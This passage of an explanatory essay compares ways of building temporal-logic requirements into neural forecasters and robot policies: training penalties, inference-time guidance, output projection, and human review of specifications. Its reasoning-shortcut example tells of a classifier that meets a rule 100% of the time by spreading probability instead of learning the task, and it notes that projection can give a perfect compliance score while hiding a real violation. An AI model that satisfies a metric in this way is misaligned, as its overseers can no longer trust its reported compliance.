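The second target is a projection of the network's own prediction, so a compliant prediction incurs no penalty from it. Ma and colleagues tested this on six artificial datasets, each built to obey one type of requirement. Training raised an LSTM's compliance from 0.84% to 75.64% on one dataset and from 56.68% to 83.09% on another. On the dataset about unusual cases, such as a crowd after a concert, compliance rose only from 59.54% to 61.85%, because such cases are rare in the training data.

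The two sets of results are compatible. Some of the networks in the STLnet tests broke their requirement most of the time, so training had a lot to correct, whereas the Los Angeles forecaster already had 87.5% compliance before the penalty was added. Attacks then gave the forecaster inputs unlike those on which it had learned to comply, and the penalty, which applied only during training, could not correct the resulting forecasts. Such training can make a model tend to comply, but only verification could guarantee that it does.

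A model can also satisfy the requirement without learning what its designers wanted. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an image classifier with a rule that it must not read certain rotated digits as a 9. With one training method, the classifier met the rule 100% of the time by spreading its probability over all the other digits instead of identifying the right one. A forecaster could similarly predict a safe, average altitude regardless of the readings.

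### Steering the model while it runs

A stronger form checks the output as the model produces it and pushes it towards compliance. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) applies this to a robot whose task is to move a can. The robot's diffusion policy generates a sequence of actions in several denoising steps. A second network, the world model, predicts where those actions would take the robot. The software computes the satisfaction margin of the predicted path and adjusts the actions in the direction that increases the margin.

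The robot completed its task every time, and violations fell from over 80% for the baselines to 4%. The method needed no retraining, so an operator could add a requirement after deployment, whereas SpecGuard needs further training whenever its limits change. But a 4% violation rate is too high for a limit that prevents collisions. The method also judges compliance from predicted states, so a false sensor reading at the start could make an unsafe path appear safe.

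Another problem is how strongly to enforce the constraint. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026), which deals with the shapes of molecules, notes that weak guidance fails to satisfy the constraint and strong guidance lowers sample quality. LogiC-Diff requires a similar choice of α, the weight in its final blend. It learns α in training from a loss that rewards both accuracy and compliance, so the result is a compromise between the two.

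### Enforcing compliance on the output

The strongest way to write a specification into a model is to change the output until it complies and let no later step alter it. One version of STLnet projects every forecast this way, and it met 100% of the requirements in the artificial tests. Hard projection of the output also met 100% in LogiC-Diff's tests.

The resulting loss in accuracy is unclear because the results table in the LogiC-Diff paper disagrees with the accompanying text. The next table compares the two for the PGD attack.

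| Variant | Error in the results table | Error in the text | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of the input only | 0.277 | 0.320 | 88.0% |
| Projection of the output only | 0.225 | 0.322 | 100% |
| Projection of both | 0.221 | 0.319 | 100% |
| LogiC-Diff | 0.197 | 0.197 | 86.9% |
| LogiC-Diff, then projection of the output | 0.173 | No figure, but worse than LogiC-Diff | 100% |

The choice between the two versions matters because they disagree about how much projection improves accuracy. According to the text, projection produces compliant forecasts that are hardly more accurate than undefended ones, and the learned repair provides most of the improvement. In the results table, simple projection of the output is as accurate as the best adversarial training (0.226), and adding it to LogiC-Diff gives both perfect compliance and the lowest error. An engineer who believed the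 table would have no reason to leave out the final projection.

According to the caption, the team added the projection results during an extended evaluation, so the text may describe an earlier set of runs. The extended tests on other attacks took their input limits from unattacked readings and their output limits from the first 2,000 test targets. If the team produced the new projection rows in the same way, projection used partial information about the correct answers, and its 0.173 is not comparable with LogiC-Diff's 0.197. Until someone reruns the tests behind these rows, neither version is a safe basis for choosing a design.

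Another limit is that some methods can enforce only simple requirements. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) converts STL into control barrier functions, and to do so it excludes "until", "or", and nested operators such as "eventually always". An engineer could not directly write "pass the crane on the left or on the right", or "eventually return to the safe altitude and stay there".

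Projection can also distort a model's predictions. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) points out that projecting a diffusion model's output at every step can bias the samples. Even a single projection moves every forecast below 10 m to exactly 10 m, whether it was 9.9 m or 2 m. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) proposes changing what the network outputs. For the drone, the network could output any number z, and the software could compute the altitude as 10 + eᶻ, which is always above 10. Forecasts would then comply without clustering at the limit, although the construction has to suit the particular requirement.

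### Facts about the world and limits on the machine

Enforcing a requirement can improve or worsen a forecast, depending on whether the drone will actually meet the requirement. Suppose the forecast height is 9 m and projection raises it to the required minimum of 10 m. This brings the forecast closer to the truth if the drone will be at 10 m or higher, but doubles the error from 1 m to 2 m if the drone will be at 8 m.

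Some requirements are facts about the world, such as that a road cannot carry more traffic than its capacity. A forecast that breaks one of these is certainly wrong, and projecting it onto values that meet the requirement can help. Other requirements are limits that someone wants the machine to respect, but that machines and people can break. LogiC-Diff includes both kinds, since it requires traffic to stay within road capacity and speeds in a zone to stay below the limit, which real drivers often exceed.

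Enforcing a limit of the second kind on a forecast could be dangerous. If a forecaster correctly predicts that a drone will sink to 9 m, the controller can respond by climbing. If projection raises the forecast to the 10 m limit, the controller receives no warning and the drone breaks the limit. The forecaster would still get a perfect compliance score, because projection removed the violation from its forecast. Such limits belong on the commands, where a shield can enforce them, or in the planner that chooses the machine's next action.

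When the team varied the quality of the specifications, removing a moderate share of the requirements or widening their limits had little effect. Performance became noticeably worse when the limits were too tight, did not match the data or contradicted one another. The same reasoning helps to explain this difference, because a wrong requirement changes readings that were true, while a missing one leaves a false reading uncorrected.

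LogiC-Diff takes its limits from past data, so drift could turn them into wrong requirements. If a plant installed a stronger pump, for example, the repair could pull true readings back towards the old pump's range and pass the altered readings to the forecaster as normal.

Coverage also matters, because different requirements protect against different attacks. Removing the requirements that keep each channel within a range raised the error under PGD from 0.197 to 0.224. Removing those that make related channels agree raised it to 0.229, but made almost no difference under dropout. Yet in both PGD tests, the share of requirements met rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.1% and 87.2%. These differences are well within the margin of error, but they are a reason not to use compliance as a substitute for accuracy.

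People are poor at spotting a wrong specification, even a short one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether an STL specification would ensure that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan meeting it would lose. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

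Participants tended to err by approving faulty specifications, which is more dangerous than rejecting sound ones. When a specification allowed the robots to lose, they were more often wrong than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Most participants were not specialists, and a control engineer who knows the plant might do better. Still, Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable and found that none had tested this on people. A written requirement is easier to inspect than 66,000 network parameters, but a reviewer may still approve a faulty requirement.

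An alternative is to ask people to judge behaviour instead of formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example sequences as acceptable or not, and the software discards every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. An operator who could not write "always above 10 m after take-off" as a formula could still reject a flight that dipped to 8 m. The method uses a simpler temporal logic than STL, one that does not handle continuous signals, and the specification can only be as good as the user's labels.

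### From compliant forecasts to a compliant machine

The quickest useful experiment would be to rerun the disputed projection tests. The LogiC-Diff code is public, so another group could take the limits only from the training data and report every variant's error on the same test windows. The results would show whether enforcement makes forecasts less accurate and whether the learned repair adds anything to projection.

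It would not show whether the machine complies, because LogiC-Diff's tests ended with the forecast. To find out, researchers would need to connect the forecaster to a controller, for instance on a simulated drone that climbs when the forecast shows it sinking too low. They could compare forecasters that use training penalties, LogiC-Diff or hard projection with an undefended forecaster whose controller has a shield. An external record of the drone's true altitude would show how often each version broke the altitude limit.

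The attacks should include slow offsets that satisfy every written requirement, and some runs should use a deliberately wrong specification, such as a minimum altitude of 5 m instead of 10 m. The comparison should also separate requirements that describe the drone's physics from those that limit its behaviour. If hard projection made every forecast comply but the drone sank below 10 m as often as before, the specification would have changed only the model's output. LogiC-Diff would justify its added complexity only if it reduced real violations by more than the shield did.
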